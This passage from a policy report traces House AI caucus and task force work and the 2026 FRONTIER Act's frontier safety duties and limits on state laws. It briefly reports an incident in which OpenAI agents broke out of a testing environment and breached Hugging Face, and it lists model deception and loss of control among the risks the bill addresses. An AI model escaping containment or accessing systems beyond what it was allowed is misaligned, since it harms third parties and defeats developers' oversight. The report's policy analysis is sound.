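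The bill did not advance past committee approval, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). A successor bill from Obernolte cleared the same committee unanimously in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the successor would authorize $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient", but he withdrew his own amendment to raise the amount to $100 million.

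### Why House leaders set up a task force

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the House AI Task Force and each appointed 12 members. They asked for a report with "bipartisan policy proposals developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction", according to the announcement quoted by DLA Piper.

The reference to committees probably explains why the leaders wanted a new body, since a caucus has no standing to negotiate with committees on the leaders' behalf. The task force's 24 members came from 20 committees, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP* (2026). The Senate was also moving first. Its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had held a series of AI forums in fall 2023 and was preparing a policy framework.

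Many members of the task force already belonged to the caucus, including three of the caucus's four leaders. Obernolte chaired the task force, with Lieu as co-chair, and Eshoo and Beyer were members. McCaul, the fourth caucus leader, did not take part.

The task force heard from more than 100 experts and published its report in December 2024. The 273-page report made more than 80 recommendations, and all 24 members endorsed 14 specific bills, Beyer said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*. Shortly before publication, Eshoo told Axios (2024) that the report mentioned the CREATE AI Act throughout.

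The task force's leaders favored better testing and voluntary standards over new legal duties for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their preference is clear in the American Leadership in AI Act, the 2026 package in which Obernolte and Lieu tried to put many of the report's recommendations into law. For safety, the package relies on voluntary standards, testing frameworks and best practices from NIST, along with support for whistleblowers.

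### Reactions to the pace and the ambition

Outside observers mostly complained that Congress was slow. In August 2024 the law firm Mintz wrote that the "lack of urgency" would strengthen the case of people who think Congress cannot keep up with AI. Mintz also wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that only one of the ten bills, the one on deepfake pornography, would change substantive law. The others called for measures such as studies, coordination and training materials. The CREATE AI Act, one of the ten, was modest by this standard, but Congress did not pass it.

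Engine, a policy group for startups, argued in its *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024) that if Congress failed to pass even widely supported bills, states would have a justification for writing their own AI rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later questioned the ambition of the task force's agenda. When Obernolte and Lieu introduced their 2026 package, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said it had "strong ideas for responsible governance" but that a national framework should start with mandatory testing and evaluation. The criticism also applies to the caucus leaders' earlier bills, none of which would have required a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

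### Did the task force replace the caucus?

House leaders may have turned to a task force because the caucus lacked authority. The task force had a mandate the caucus never had, and by September 2024 its leaders were sponsoring the main House bill on AI safety. But the task force could not hold markups or schedule votes either. Beyer said the bills it endorsed failed to reach the full House "for strange but real reasons". Much the same had happened to the caucus's bills. The task force also ended with the 118th Congress, while the caucus still exists.

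The caucus probably contributed to the task force by helping interested members find each other and giving them a record that party leaders could see when choosing whom to appoint. The two groups shared members, and the CREATE AI Act clearly carried over from one to the other. It is harder to show that the caucus trained the people who ran the task force. Obernolte had a master's degree in AI long before he entered Congress, and members who join a caucus already care about its subject.

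The caucus's lack of authority better explains why the House needed a second group. In 2025 members of both parties were urging Johnson to create another task force, according to Beyer, who by then was a co-chair of the caucus. In 2026 House Democrats discussed forming a new bipartisan AI group if they won the majority, IAPP noted. The caucus was already a bipartisan AI group, but House leaders had not asked it to write policy.

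## 2025 to 2026: state AI laws, frontier safety and a second caucus

The caucus's leaders readily agreed that researchers needed more computing power, but they disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Obernolte wanted a single national set of rules for AI developers. Beyer and Matsui wanted states to stay free to write their own, at least while there were no federal rules.

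### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to the bill that became that year's budget law. Obernolte argued for the ban, and Beyer and Matsui opposed it. The House passed the bill by one vote, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Late in the year Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the NDAA for fiscal 2026. They gave up in early December, after members of both parties objected.

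Congress had authorized the NAIRR task force through the NDAA in 2020, when hardly anyone opposed it. Preemption faced determined opponents, and such a contested proposal can endanger the whole defense bill, so party leaders have good reason to leave it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the question of overriding state laws stayed open in Congress. Beyer opposed the order, and in 2026 he and Matsui joined other Democrats in sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel it. The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled House.

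### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte worked with Democrats on his next two proposals. In April 2026 he and Ted Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which left AI safety to voluntary standards. On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the more ambitious Great American AI Act. It would take away some of the states' power over AI developers for three years in exchange for binding federal duties on the largest developers.

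The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and submit to outside reviews twice a year. The draft would also have written into law NAIRR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years, after which its authority would have ended along with the block on state laws.

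The draft bill's sponsors argued that protections should not exist "only in a handful of states" and that companies should not have to follow dozens of different systems, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said fifty different state laws would put the United States behind China.

Critics objected from both directions:

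- NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that data-sharing rules would expose trade secrets.
- Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum of state rules into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.
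- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

History supports Carson's argument, because states had passed frontier safety laws and Congress had not. But the draft was a much better offer than the 2025 ban, which would have blocked state laws without setting any federal safety rules. The White House was another obstacle. It had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios noted, and days before the draft came out Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models.

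### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other backers introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It is the strongest safety bill any caucus leader has sponsored. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives larger developers more duties, and each group in this table also has the duties of the groups above it.

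| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government |
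| Very large frontier | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Hire a licensed reviewer to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The framework and audit requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be exempt however much it spent. It would still have to publish a report with each model it released, but that report has to include only the risk assessments done under a safety framework, and the laboratory would not need to have a framework.

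The bill deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
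- a model evading the control of its developer or user

**Disclosure.** A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, secures its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. About every three months, it would also send the government a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries are important because a company may keep its most capable model in-house for months before customers can use it.

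An independent auditor checks each year whether a large developer has kept its own promises. For a very large developer, a licensed independent reviewer decides whether those promises are adequate and must report at least every six months. The company must give the reviewer unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

The reviewer would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to judgment, because a reviewer who expects AI to cure major diseases could accept a great deal of risk. The company would have to answer the reviewer's recommendations within two weeks. The bill does not require the company to adopt them, though later regulations could require corrective action in some cases. The company would also choose and hire its reviewer. To limit this conflict of interest, reviewers would need a federal license and would have to show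 that they are independent of the AI industry.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

Each violation of the disclosure, reporting or review rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to ten years in prison.

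The FRONTIER Act differs most clearly from the caucus leaders' earlier bills in that it would let the government order a model stopped. The earlier bills let a company disclose a danger and carry on. But a company would not need permission to release a model, so the government would have to notice the danger and act in time. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

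### State laws under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, apply general laws and set rules for their own agencies. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies under the federal act.

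This is narrower than the preemption in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. The sponsors intend it to preempt existing state laws, although the word "new" might suggest otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The bill also shields more companies from state regulation than it regulates itself. The federal duties apply only above the size thresholds, which regulators could raise but not lower, while the limit on state laws protects anyone who builds an AI model. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, states could not require their developers to disclose catastrophic risks or hire auditors, and federal regulators could not use the act to do so, unless Congress amended it.

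### Reactions, and the caucus's part in the bill

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He liked that it leaves technical standards to reviewers, who can update them as the technology changes. Fathom, a group that favors independent verification of AI, also endorsed it. Trahan's office says AI safety organizations and companies support it too.

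*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how the bill sets up the office that would carry it out. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. But it creates that job in a single definition and authorizes no general funding for a staff.

Houchin promoted the bill by pointing to an incident that same week in which OpenAI agents had broken out of the company's testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might have required the company to report such an incident promptly, but it has no specific rule on how companies must contain models during tests. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's six sponsors, sought to add one and asked for a committee markup in September,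 according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The Speaker had referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The bill is not law as of December and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

Any contribution from the caucus as a body is hard to find. Obernolte is the only one of its four co-chairs among the sponsors, and Trahan has never been a co-chair. Neither the June announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), nor the July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), mentions the caucus. In the June announcement,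 Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the draft built on the House AI Task Force. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, the committee with the main claim to jurisdiction over the bill, so they had a reason to work together even without the caucus.

### The September letter

On September 16 Trahan and Beyer led a letter from ten House members asking the leaders of both parties for an "urgent Congressional response" to the recent AI incidents. Lieu signed, as did Republicans Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, but Matsui and McCaul did not. The signers called the incidents "warning shots" and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills that the House could take up (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

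Beyer and Obernolte could therefore agree that Congress had to act, even though they disagreed about state laws. The passages Trahan's office quoted do not mention preemption, which probably made it easier for both to sign.

The letter's complaint about House leaders was fair. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House did take up a bill that week on what data centers pay for electricity. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, but on September 29 he and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models.

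The co-chairs' failure to pass standalone AI bills is not unusual. A selective tracker kept by the law firm Steptoe listed only one AI bill from any member that had become law on its own as of August 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, did pass on its own. It had a narrow purpose, addressed a harm with identifiable victims, and required much less of AI developers than a frontier safety law would. Nextgov reported that in May 2025 Beyer blamed the crowded agenda, including the budget bill, for the lack of progress on the task force's 14 favored bills.

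### A second caucus

On November 19, 2026, Beyer helped launch another group, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. His co-chairs are George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The 26 founding members include Obernolte and Matsui, so McCaul is the only one of the older caucus's four co-chairs who has not joined. April McClain Delaney of Maryland, who is married to the older caucus's founder, John Delaney, is also a member.

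Beyer, one of the older caucus's leaders, called it "educational" and said the new caucus would work on policy. This is the most direct judgment of the older caucus from these two years. He was describing a division of labor more than a failure, since the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus still gives its purpose as informing policymakers. But Olson's motto for it had been "Educate then Legislate", and Beyer was now moving the legislative part to the new caucus.

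Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) sets out what the new group plans to do:

- write AI safety proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills
- bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members soon after a serious AI incident
- keep congressional offices informed and put them in touch with outside experts
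- campaign publicly for AI safety through statements, opinion articles and press events
- give members who are not on the relevant committees a way to influence legislation

The briefings and the help for offices are close to what the older caucus was supposed to provide. The new group also intends to take positions on bills, which is a larger change. Its founders list "loss of control over advanced systems" among the risks that Congress should address, whereas Delaney and Olson told the public in 2017 that an AI takeover would not happen.

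An endorsement could help a bill by showing House leaders that it has bipartisan support. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered notable given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. Including Moran, Republicans hold 8 of the group's 29 places.

Its members will also have to deal with the preemption dispute. Four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, Obernolte, Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam, belong to the group, as do Beyer, Matsui and other Democrats who have fought to protect state laws. If the group endorses the bill as written, it will endorse permanent limits on what states can require. It could avoid the dispute by backing only bills that leave state laws alone, but that would rule out the FRONTIER Act, the most developed frontier safety bill in the House.

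### Who will still be there in January

Matsui won reelection in November against another Democrat, Mai Vang (CBS News, 2026). Obernolte also won reelection (VoteWiser, *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*). McCaul announced in 2025 that he would not run again, so the older caucus will need at least one new leader if it keeps four. Beyer took on a leadership role in the new caucus after the election, which suggests that he expects to stay.

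Democrats will control both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Beyer and Matsui will then be in the majority, which chairs the committees and schedules votes, while Obernolte will be in the minority. His support may still matter because Trump can veto any AI law, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto.

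Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers, a power that neither AI caucus has.
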